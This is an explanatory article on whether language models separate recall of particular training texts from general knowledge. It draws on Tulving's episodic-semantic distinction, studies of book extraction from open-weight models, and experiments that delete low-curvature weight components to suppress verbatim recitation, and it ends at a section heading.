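# Separating recall of training episodes from general knowledge in language models

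## Kinds of memory, and what they could mean in a language model

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of memory that people can put into words. Episodic memory is memory of a particular past event and its context, such as when and where it happened. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and concepts without memory of when or how one learned them. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives the examples of remembering a trip to Paris from a few years ago, which is episodic, and remembering that Paris is the capital of France, which is semantic.

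Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also keep much of what their training text contained. They can name the capital of France, and some can reproduce whole chapters of a novel word for word. Researchers disagree about whether these are two kinds of memory. Some think recitation and general ability use different weights, the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Others think both depend on the same weights, and a third group thinks the weights hold no memory of events at all. The dispute matters to developers who want a model without certain dangerous knowledge, because they need to know whether removing its memory of particular texts would also remove what it learned from them.

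### Tulving's distinction

The psychologist Endel Tulving, of the University of Toronto, proposed the distinction in a 1972 book chapter. The Globe and Mail's *Cognitive Psychologist Endel Tulving Shed Light on How Human Memory Functions* quotes the chapter's description of "two parallel and partially overlapping information processing systems". At that stage, he distinguished the systems mainly by whether their information concerned events a person had lived through or general facts.

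In the standard laboratory memory experiment, people study a list of words and then say which ones they remember. Tulving had counted this as a test of episodic memory, but by 1983 he thought that was a mistake (Tulving, 2002, *Episodic Memory*). Experimenters asked what was on the list but hardly ever where or when the words had appeared. They also took a correct answer as proof of conscious remembering, although people can give the same answer when they remember the word appearing, when they merely know that it appeared, or when they have no awareness of having encountered it before.

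The later definition requires the rememberer to be aware of re-living the event as part of their own past, which Tulving calls autonoetic (self-knowing) awareness. He thought it was probably unique to humans. Other researchers use a less demanding definition, which requires only that an animal retain what happened, where and when. DeChant cites the scrub jay, which behaves as if it remembers which food it hid, where and how long ago. Experiments on language models can test only whether a model meets this behavioural definition, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is aware of re-living anything.

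*An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* points out that Tulving argued from 1972 onward that episodic and semantic memory depend on each other. On his account, memory systems share some components while each has others of its own. *GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which general knowledge influences the recall of events, such as people "remembering" a word that fits the theme of a list but was never on it. Some shared machinery in a language model would therefore not by itself rule out a distinction like Tulving's.

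Tulving reports a criticism from the 1980s. Neal Cohen, who accepted multiple memory systems, remarked that one could just as easily divide memory into memory for things with sharp boundaries and memory for things with fuzzy ones. Any set of abilities can be sorted into two groups, so the claim that there are two systems needs evidence that the groups work differently.

### Evidence from damaged brains

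Psychologists look for double dissociations as evidence that two abilities rely on separate systems. If one type of brain damage impairs the first ability but spares the second, the first may simply be harder, and so more easily disrupted by any damage. If another type of damage impairs the second ability but spares the first, difficulty alone can't explain both results.

A motorcycle accident at age 30 left Tulving's patient K.C. unable to recall a single event from his life, though his intelligence and language were normal. He still knew facts about his own life, such as the make and colour of a car he had owned. He could find his parents' summer cottage on a map and knew that he had spent a lot of time there. He could also explain how stalactites differ from stalagmites, but he had no memory of being evacuated from his home, with tens of thousands of others, after a train carrying deadly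 chemicals derailed.

Critics such as Fergus Craik replied that facts may survive only because people rehearse them more often than events. Tulving's group tested this by teaching K.C. 64 new three-word sentences, such as "reporter sent review", over many widely spaced sessions, and then testing him with fragments such as "reporter sent". He slowly learned a substantial part of them and retained it over weeks and months, without recollecting any visit to the laboratory. This result greatly weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, because Larry Squire and Stuart Zola have suggested that amnesic patients who learn facts in this way may keep a small, hard-to-detect remnant of episodic memory.

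The opposite pattern appears in semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose the meanings of words and things. Maguire, Kumaran and colleagues (2010) followed a patient called AM in *Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia*. At his first examination, AM could name only 4 of the 30 items on a standard naming test, but he accurately described a day trip he had taken to France the week before. Over the next few years he lost the meaning of "garden" and "hobby" and called weeds "rubbish plants". To test his memory of events, the researchers asked his wife to choose 75 photographs of family occasions that he had probably not looked at for a long time, and showed him 25 of them in each of three yearly brain scans. His recall was intact at first, declined gradually and collapsed only late in the disease.

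AM is a clearer case than most. *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past* reports that studies of semantic dementia have given inconsistent results, though most find recent personal memories relatively well preserved and older ones impaired. This may be because retelling has made the older memories more like general knowledge.

Artificial neural networks raise a more basic worry about the inference. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, and so made better use of one set of connections. Damage to that set hurt performance more on concrete words, while damage to another set hurt it more on abstract words. This was a double dissociation, although the network had no module for either kind of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't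 Mean Much* reports apparent dissociations even in a network with a single mechanism, where they were the expected extremes of ordinary variation in performance. The same caution applies directly to language models, where researchers can delete chosen weights and see which abilities fail. If deleting some weights mainly hurt recall of training episodes and deleting others mainly hurt general knowledge, that would show that the two abilities depend on the weights differently, but would not by itself show that the model has two memory systems.

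### Familiarity, recollection and source

Psychologists also distinguish two forms of recognition. In familiarity, a person has only a sense of having met something before, while in recollection they remember the occasion. Someone who sees a face on a train and is sure they know it, but has no idea from where, is experiencing familiarity.

*Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted* also reports a double dissociation between recollection and familiarity. Patients who had the standard operation for temporal lobe epilepsy lost recollection but kept familiarity. Patient NB, whose surgeons removed tissue only from the perirhinal and entorhinal cortices, showed the opposite pattern. The question is still open. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* describes the rival view that a single memory signal underlies both, and that recollection is what a strong signal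 feels like.

Source memory is a closely related idea. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* defines it as memory for where, when or how a person acquired a piece of information, as distinct from memory for the item itself, and notes that tests of source are harder than tests of the item. Many people can repeat a statistic without remembering where they read it. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* treats source memory as a characteristic component of human episodic memory. Experimenters can test it in subjects that cannot report any experience, which makes it useful for studying animals and machines.

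### Weights and context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with weights set at random and a very large collection of text. For each passage, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right tokens less probability. For a passage $z$ and weights $\theta$, the loss is

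$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The program then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A training episode is one such occasion, on which a particular text helps to update the weights. In practice each step averages over a batch of many texts, so one text's contribution arrives already mixed with others. Developers repeat the step a great many times. Afterwards they usually train the model further, on sample conversations and on answers that people or programs have scored, again by adjusting the weights.

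A training episode leaves only a slight shift in weights that every other episode also shifts. The model does not keep the text itself, and the training procedure adds no label for when the text came up or where it was from. By contrast, GENESIS, the computer model of human memory that D'Alessandro and colleagues built, stores each episode as a separate entry and includes a code for the time of the experience. If a language model's weights hold anything similar, it has to be a by-product of learning to predict tokens.

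The context window contains the text a model can use while it produces an answer, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. The model computes on these tokens directly, in their original order, and can usually copy them exactly. They do not change the weights, and once they drop out of the window, the model cannot access them unless another program puts them back. Some researchers locate a language model's episodic memory, if it has one, in the context window.

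### Three meanings of "episodic"

Memory of a training episode could mean three things when applied to a language model's weights. It could mean exact content, where the weights hold the wording of a particular training text so that the model can reproduce it. It could mean source, which is information about when in training the model was trained on the text, or which publication the text appeared in. It could also mean recognition, the ability to tell a training text from an equally plausible text that the model was never trained on. Recognition is close to what psychologists call familiarity, and source is close to source memory. Exact content has no special tie to episodes in psychology, since an actor can know a part without remembering any rehearsal.

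Evidence for one kind of memory is not evidence for the others. K.C. could complete "reporter sent" with the right word but could not remember the lesson, so a correct completion does not by itself show memory of the occasion. A similar problem arises with language models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4's developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, but it could reproduce four short passages from this one. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and were very likely in its training data from elsewhere on the internet. The output alone does not show which copy of a quotation the model learned from.

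People can also recognize something without being able to recall it exactly, as when someone knows a tune on hearing it but cannot hum it. Similarly, a model might give slightly higher probabilities to a text from its training data than to a comparable new one, yet fall far short of reproducing it. An observer who can read those probabilities has a better chance of detecting this than a user who asks the model whether it has seen the text, because the difference need not affect the model's answer.

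### Three measures

Suppose this invented sentence appears in a small-town newsletter and nowhere else in a model's training data: "The ferry clock at Tormouth has run eleven minutes slow since 1962, when a gull nested in the works."

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word when given its beginning, and prefix-and-suffix extraction tests for it. The experimenter splits a passage in two, gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. Here the prefix might be "The ferry clock at Tormouth has run eleven minutes". The simplest version looks only at the continuation the model rates most likely, token by token. Cooper and colleagues use a finer version, which computes the probability of the whole suffix. For a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens,

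$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the suffix gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability, $p_z$, is at least 0.1%, which means the model would produce it at least once in a thousand tries on average.

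Extraction alone cannot separate a text that a model owes to one document from a text that it would have predicted anyway. Counterfactual memorization addresses this by comparing models whose training data included the text with models whose training data did not:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the text, $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is a model trained on that subset and $M$ is performance on $x$, for example the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many subsets. If models trained with the newsletter predict 90% of the tokens in the Tormouth sentence, and models trained without it predict 35% from grammar and general knowledge of clocks, counterfactual memorization is 0.55. For a common proverb the two figures might be 98%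 and 97%, since hundreds of other documents contain it, so the difference is almost nothing even though any of the models can recite the proverb. The drawback of this measure is that it requires training many models.

Factual knowledge is information that a model can give in wordings and contexts other than those of its training text, so experimenters test for it with newly worded questions. They might ask how far wrong the public clock at the Tormouth landing is, or whether a passenger who sets her watch by it will be early or late for the boat (she will be late). A model that completes the newsletter's sentence but fails these questions has verbatim memorization without factual knowledge, and the reverse is true of a model that answers them but cannot complete the sentence.

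None of these measures tests source memory or recognition. To test source memory, an experimenter would have to ask the model which publication carried the story and check that it did better than a sensible guess, since a story about a gull in a ferry clock sounds like local news and the model could guess a local paper without remembering the source. A test of recognition would mix the true sentence with decoys, such as one in which the clock runs nine minutes fast, and check whether the model can pick out the sentence that was in its training data.

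### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues measured in detail how much text models hold word for word. They ran the extraction test on 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, which included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. In each book, they took a passage of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix, then moved ten characters along and repeated the test until they reached the end. Their main measure for each book is coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable suffix.

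Most models memorized very little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model that memorized the most of any in the study, only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 were extractable. But the amount memorized varied enormously between books. The same model memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is about 96%. A comparison with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* shows that coverage of *Harry Potter* remains high even when the required probability rises well above 0.1%.

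| Model | Book | Coverage at $p_z \ge$ 1% | at $p_z \ge$ 10% | at $p_z \ge$ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

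The researchers then extracted a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a search method that keeps the most likely continuations at each step. After that, they intervened only to insert a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

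The controls make it very unlikely that a fluent model would produce such passages by chance. When the researchers tested Llama models on a novel published in 2025, after the models' training had ended, no suffix reached a probability of even $10^{-13}$ percent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. If anything, the procedure undercounts memorized text, because a failed extraction may only mean that the prompt was too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is about 12.5% with prefixes of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with prefixes of 800 tokens.

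All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for current models may differ. Within the Llama family, newer versions typically memorized more than older versions of similar size. How much of a book a model memorizes also depends on more than the model's size and whether the book was in its training data. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B and under 6% for two models of similar size from other developers.

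The study provides less evidence about single training episodes. Cooper and colleagues included popular titles partly because they suspected that copies and quotations elsewhere would increase memorization, and the passages of *Beloved* that the seven largest models all memorized contain quotations found across the internet. The most striking results, including those for *Harry Potter*, are therefore probably repeated-text memorization, in which a passage occurs many times in the training data. Rare-text memorization, in which a passage occurs only a few times, is closer to what "episodic" suggests. Coverage figures cannot distinguish the two types without a count of how often each passage occurred.

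## The view that recitation and general ability use different weights

Extraction tests measure how much text a model can reproduce, but not which weights it uses to do so. If recitation and general ability used different weights, developers could delete the weights used for recitation and keep those used for general ability. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested that AI agents might work better with less memorized knowledge, and that developers should look for ways to remove some of it while keeping a "cognitive core". Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, quotes this suggestion in its explainer *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* and describes a relevant experiment.

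In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues give the best evidence so far that recitation and reasoning depend on different weights. They deleted parts of a language model's weights, which stopped nearly all exact recitation of the memorized passages they tested but had little effect on logical reasoning. They chose which parts to delete by ranking them by loss curvature, without using a list of passages to remove.

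### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Curvature is how fast the rate of change of the loss itself changes as the weights move in a given direction. A direction here is usually a combination of many weights that move together. Near the end of training the loss has little slope left, so a small move of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $d$ raises it by roughly

$$L(\theta + \varepsilon d) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\varepsilon^2,$$

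where $c$ is the curvature along $d$. With a curvature of 100, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. With a curvature of 2, the same move adds only 0.01.

Merullo and colleagues looked for memorized text in the weight directions where the loss, averaged over a large amount of text, has the lowest curvature. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because exact recitation depends on a precise setting of some weights and a small disturbance breaks it. Averaging reverses the ranking, so the directions with high curvature for one memorized example have low curvature on average.

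To see why, suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction, in which the loss has curvature 100 on that passage and zero on the other 999. The average curvature in each of these private directions is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Suppose another direction helps with grammar and has curvature 2 on every passage, and therefore on average. For any single passage, the private direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one, but averaged over all the passages, the shared direction is 20 times as sharp as any private one. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature would therefore remove the private ones first.

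Facts can fall anywhere on this scale. A fact might have its own direction, with a curvature of 20 on every passage that uses it. If ten of the 1,000 passages use it, the average is 0.2, close to the memorized passages. If 300 use it, the average is 6, well above grammar. A direction's rank depends on how many passages use it and how strongly, regardless of what the direction is for.

### Deleting the flat directions

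A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's information separately. Merullo and colleagues edited weight matrices in the MLP layers. Each matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output vector $Wa$. An exact table of curvatures for a matrix of 10 million weights would need 100 trillion entries, so the team approximated it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015 as a way to speed up training.

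The first step is to run the model on about 20 million tokens from its training mixtures. At each token, the program records the input $a$ and the gradient $g$, which is how the loss would respond to small changes in the matrix's output. To compute the loss, it draws the "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels. It then averages the records into two covariance matrices:

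$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

$A$ describes which input patterns are common and strong, and $G$ describes which changes in the output affect the loss. The second step combines them into an estimate of the curvature for the whole weight matrix, $F_W \approx G \otimes A$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

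The third step rewrites $W$ in terms of the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, the natural axes of the two matrices. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, each pair defines one component of $W$. The component responds to the pattern $v_j$ in the input and adds the pattern $u_i$ to the output. Its size and its estimated curvature are

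$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

In the fourth step, the program ranks the components by $\Pi_{ij}$ and keeps them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. It sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the matrix from the set $S$ that it kept:

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top.$$

If $G$ had eigenvalues 5 and 1, and $A$ had 4 and 0.5, the four components would have curvatures of 20, 4, 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 27. The first is more than 60% of the total, so a 60% threshold would delete the other three.

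The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 32 MLP layers and publicly available training data. Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose these settings by testing which of many combinations suppressed known memorized passages without harming the model too much. Choosing the layers and threshold therefore required examples of memorized text, although ranking the components does not.

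Before deleting anything, they also checked how strongly the components responded to each kind of text. At layer 22, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Both kinds of text activated directions at both ends of the ranking, to different degrees.

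### How much recitation the edit stopped

The researchers collected 1,000 passages from the training data for which the model, given a 64-token prompt, reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly. They tuned the methods on half of the passages and tested them on the other half. In a second test, they asked the model for the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations, none of which were used in tuning.

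For comparison they chose BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. Given a list of memorized passages and a sample of other text, it trains a mask, a set of on-off switches for individual weights, to find weights that matter for the listed passages but not for the other text, and then deletes them. On Pythia 2.8B, from a family of open models, a version that ignored the effect on other text cut recitation from 53.47% of the test passages to 9.90%, but raised perplexity from 21.98 to 30.08. BalancedSubnet cut recitation to 9.11% and raised perplexity only to 23.02. Some of the weights that recitation uses evidently matter for other text too, but a search for separable weights can largely avoid them.

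Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text. A perplexity of 19 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The table gives Merullo and colleagues' results for two sizes of OLMo-2. It includes a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's components by their size and uses no text.

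| Model | Edit | Test passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | Curvature (K-FAC) | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
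| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

BalancedSubnet had learned to suppress a list of training passages, but it failed to suppress most of the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed most of them, although nobody had tuned it on any quotations. This suggests that many memorized texts depend on the same region of the curvature ranking, even if each uses its own directions within it.

However, exact recitation is demanding, and almost any damage might show up there first. If the edited model made mistakes independently and at a constant rate, a 3.4% success rate at reciting 48 tokens would mean it got each token right about 93% of the time. It would then complete an eight-token quotation about 57% of the time. It completed only 16.1% of the quotations, so the length of the passages cannot explain the whole loss. General damage cannot explain it either, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity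 slightly more and left 60.0% of the quotations intact.

An experiment on images answers the same worry more directly. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorizing them. After a curvature edit to its first and last MLP layers, the classifier gave the memorized label for 3.5% of the randomly labeled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorized label was no harder to produce than the true one, since either required a single choice among the same options. The edit removed components that had been overriding a general ability the classifier still had.

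The SVD results weaken the claim that curvature is specially connected to memorization. On the 7B model, SVD matched the curvature edit on both tests at a slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit did better on quotations in the 1B model, and on true labels in the image classifier (66.5% against 58.9%). Merullo and colleagues think the largest components of a matrix may tend to line up with its high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. The language results most firmly establish that removing many minor components from a few late layers, whether chosen by curvature or SVD, damages recitation far more than the model's general command of text.

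These results also do not show that the passages are gone from the weights. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that suppressed text could return after further training. When they repeated the test with positionally altered prompts, the average stretch that the edited model reproduced exactly grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They also checked only the model's single most likely continuation. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test to a different edit, which changes at most five neurons' output vectors for each passage. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, some sampled at random, came close to the original. By this standard, 24.45% of 634 passages were still recoverable from OLMo-7B. A similarly strict test of the curvature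 edit might also give a figure above 3.4%.

### What else the edit damaged

If the deleted components served only recitation, everything else should have survived. Merullo and colleagues ran the edited 7B model on standard benchmarks and expressed each score as a share of the unedited model's score. On the tasks they chose to represent each ability, the model kept:

- 95–106% on logical reasoning
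- 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt contains a source for the answer
- 74–86% on closed-book questions, where the model has to supply the fact itself
- 66–74% on mathematics
- 3–16% on exact recitation.

The losses form a gradient, with no clear gap between memory and ability. Scores in the paper's appendix show that these losses also differ from those under BalancedSubnet.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
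|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (closed-book facts) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA (closed-book facts) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

The edit made the model worse at arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the unedited model and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science part hardly changed. Goodfire compares this with people, who do much of their mental arithmetic from memorized multiplication tables. Merullo and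 colleagues do not settle whether the model had memorized individual sums or whether its calculations need precise components that few other tasks use.

The evidence about logic is weaker than the percentages suggest. Some logic tasks in the appendix cannot show a loss because the unedited model was already close to guessing. For example, it judged whether arguments were valid with 54% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The gain on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", is also hard to interpret. In the printed example, both versions of the model wrongly evaluate "False or not True" as true. The edited version then correctly joins this to the rest of the expression with "and", so it reaches the right answer despite the earlier mistake. Even so, the open-book results support the main finding. The edited model loses a quarter of its score on some factual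 questions but almost nothing when the answer is in the prompt, so it can still read and use information.

How strongly a task's text activated the deleted components predicted much of this pattern. Text from the arithmetic task activated them relatively strongly, much as memorized passages did, while text from open-book questions activated them less. The researchers also sorted 26 kinds of factual relation by a rough measure of how common they are in training text, and accuracy tended to fall more on the rarer kinds. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarest kinds, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model.

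### Narrow use and particular episodes

The curvature edit separates components that a few texts use from components that many texts use. This differs from Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory. Knowing who runs a small company and knowing the largest city in France are both semantic memory, even if one fact comes up far more often than the other. Yet the edit removed much of the first kind of knowledge and little of the second. It also damaged addition, which is neither memory of an event nor, on most accounts, memory of a text.

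The memorized passages are poor examples of episodes. The samples in the appendix include website boilerplate, fragments of an HTML tutorial and a verse from the Gospel of Matthew, all of which probably occur many times in the training data, so their suppression is mainly evidence about the memorization of repeated text. The edited model still completed the preamble to the US Constitution and the verse about the pearl of great price. Very common texts, like very common facts, may be used widely enough to survive the edit.

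Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that some low-curvature components may hold precise and sophisticated structure rather than memorized or narrowly useful patterns. Similarly, a program's routine for leap years runs on few dates but is still a general rule. Low average curvature shows that a component rarely matters much to the loss, but not what the component does when it matters.

BalancedSubnet comes closer to separating particular texts from knowledge. It stopped the exact recitation of 94% of the test passages while keeping about 98% of the TriviaQA score and 97% of the PopQA score. The edit was less precise than those figures suggest, because the model often responded to a memorized prompt by repeating the word "measure", and sometimes did so after ordinary prompts. The benchmarks also covered facts in general, and neither research team tested whether a model that could no longer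 recite a given passage still knew the facts stated in it. That comparison is needed to distinguish recall of episodes from knowledge.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In the closest follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) used small networks instead of large language models, so they could compute each layer's curvature exactly rather than approximate it with K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard set of 50,000 small photographs and trained a classifier until it got every label right.

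In the network's first layer, the 45 directions of highest curvature were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on the two sets rose together throughout as the researchers restored directions. The separation therefore depends heavily on the choice of layer, as it did for Merullo and colleagues. It also depends heavily on the text or images used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, with 10% of the photographs mislabelled, curvature measured on only the correctly labelled photographs separated the two kinds of photograph well across the whole network. When the measurement included the mislabelled photographs, only some separation remained, in individual layers.

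Their results also test the averaging argument. If different items use different directions, each item's contribution to the average shrinks by a factor of about the number of items, as in the toy calculation. The noise images roughly fit this argument, since photographs dominated the high-curvature directions and noise images the low-curvature ones. But the noise images also relied on some of the same directions as each other. When the researchers deleted nine leading directions for a single noise image, accuracy on the whole noise set fell from 100% to 75.6%. The mislabelled photographs fit the argument less well, because they and the correctly labelled ones contributed in a constant ratio throughout the ranking.

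Bernstein and colleagues worked out a simple mathematical model of what can go wrong. It contains $r$ useful features and $d$ useless ones, which a linear model can exploit to fit mistakes in its $n$ training examples. Each useless feature has a variance of 1. A useful feature stands out from the useless ones only if its own variance exceeds

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}.$$

With 100 useless features and $n - r = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. Any useful feature weaker than that can't be distinguished from the noise, so a cut that removes the noise also removes the feature. This may have happened with the company chief executives, though the model is far too simple to be proof of it.

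The most encouraging result came from a small transformer trained to work out a numerical rule from examples in its context. Because the training used only a limited set of rules, the model first learned the general skill and later overfitted by memorizing the set. Deleting low-curvature directions from one of its MLP layers made it worse on the memorized rules but better on new ones, recovering about half the performance it had lost to overfitting. The same edit to an attention layer made it worse on both. The researchers warn that the pattern may change in larger models, and when the memorized content has meaning or is spread across many examples, as it usually is in language.

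In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each memorized passage, how much each weight would contribute to lowering the loss if the model trained on that passage again. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing about 0.002% of the weights ended exact recitation of the sampled passages, while the loss on similar passages that the model had not memorized rose by less than 0.1. The sample included both repeated and rare texts, with the dividing line at five occurrences in the training data.

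This is a much smaller deletion than the curvature edit, and it strengthens the case that recitation depends on some weights far more than ordinary prediction does. But the two edits change different parts of the model. Eichin and colleagues found memorization mostly in the lower layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best language results from editing layers 23 to 25 of 32. In models of up to 1 billion weights, Eichin and colleagues could stop recitation by disabling a single attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, while the curvature edit did not change attention. Recitation probably requires a chain of steps, and breaking any of them may stop it, so a successful deletion doesn't necessarily show where the model stores the wording. Eichin and colleagues say that the effects on other predictions remain unclear, and they ran no benchmarks of facts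 or arithmetic after the deletion.

### The missing half of the dissociation

All these edits damage recitation more than general ability. A double dissociation would also need a model that had lost an ability such as logical reasoning but could still recite. Merullo and colleagues could have looked for one by deleting high-curvature components and testing recitation, but they reported no such experiment.

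The paper's appendix does contain something like a crossed pattern, in which one edit did more harm to recitation and the other to a general language skill. After the curvature edit, 16.1% of the quotations remained and the score on adjective order was 72.8%. After BalancedSubnet, the figures were 60.0% and 58.8%. But adjective order is one of 27 tasks in the table, and with so many comparisons some will cross by chance, as happened in the single-mechanism networks that produced apparent double dissociations. The model edited with BalancedSubnet also tends to produce nonsense, which could have lowered its score without any loss of grammatical knowledge.

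*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports a clearer reverse pattern in a small model trained on invented facts. The model has an external memory attached to its main network, and most of its recall of single facts depends on that memory. When the researchers disabled the main network's MLP weights, accuracy on new questions that required combining two facts fell to 0.1%, but the model could still recall 20.6% of single facts on average, with a range of 0.9% to 62.4% across five training runs. The experiment compares recall of facts with the ability to combine them, and does not test verbatim memorization. The researchers also built the memory as a separate part, whereas an ordinary language model would have to develop any such division during training.

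Nobody has shown the reverse pattern in an ordinary language model, possibly because recitation depends on general ability. To recite a passage, the model has to process the prompt and keep track of its place, and it may do both with the same weights it uses for all other text. If so, damage severe enough to destroy general ability would also destroy recitation, even if the wording were stored in separate weights.

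## The view that memorized text shares its machinery with general ability

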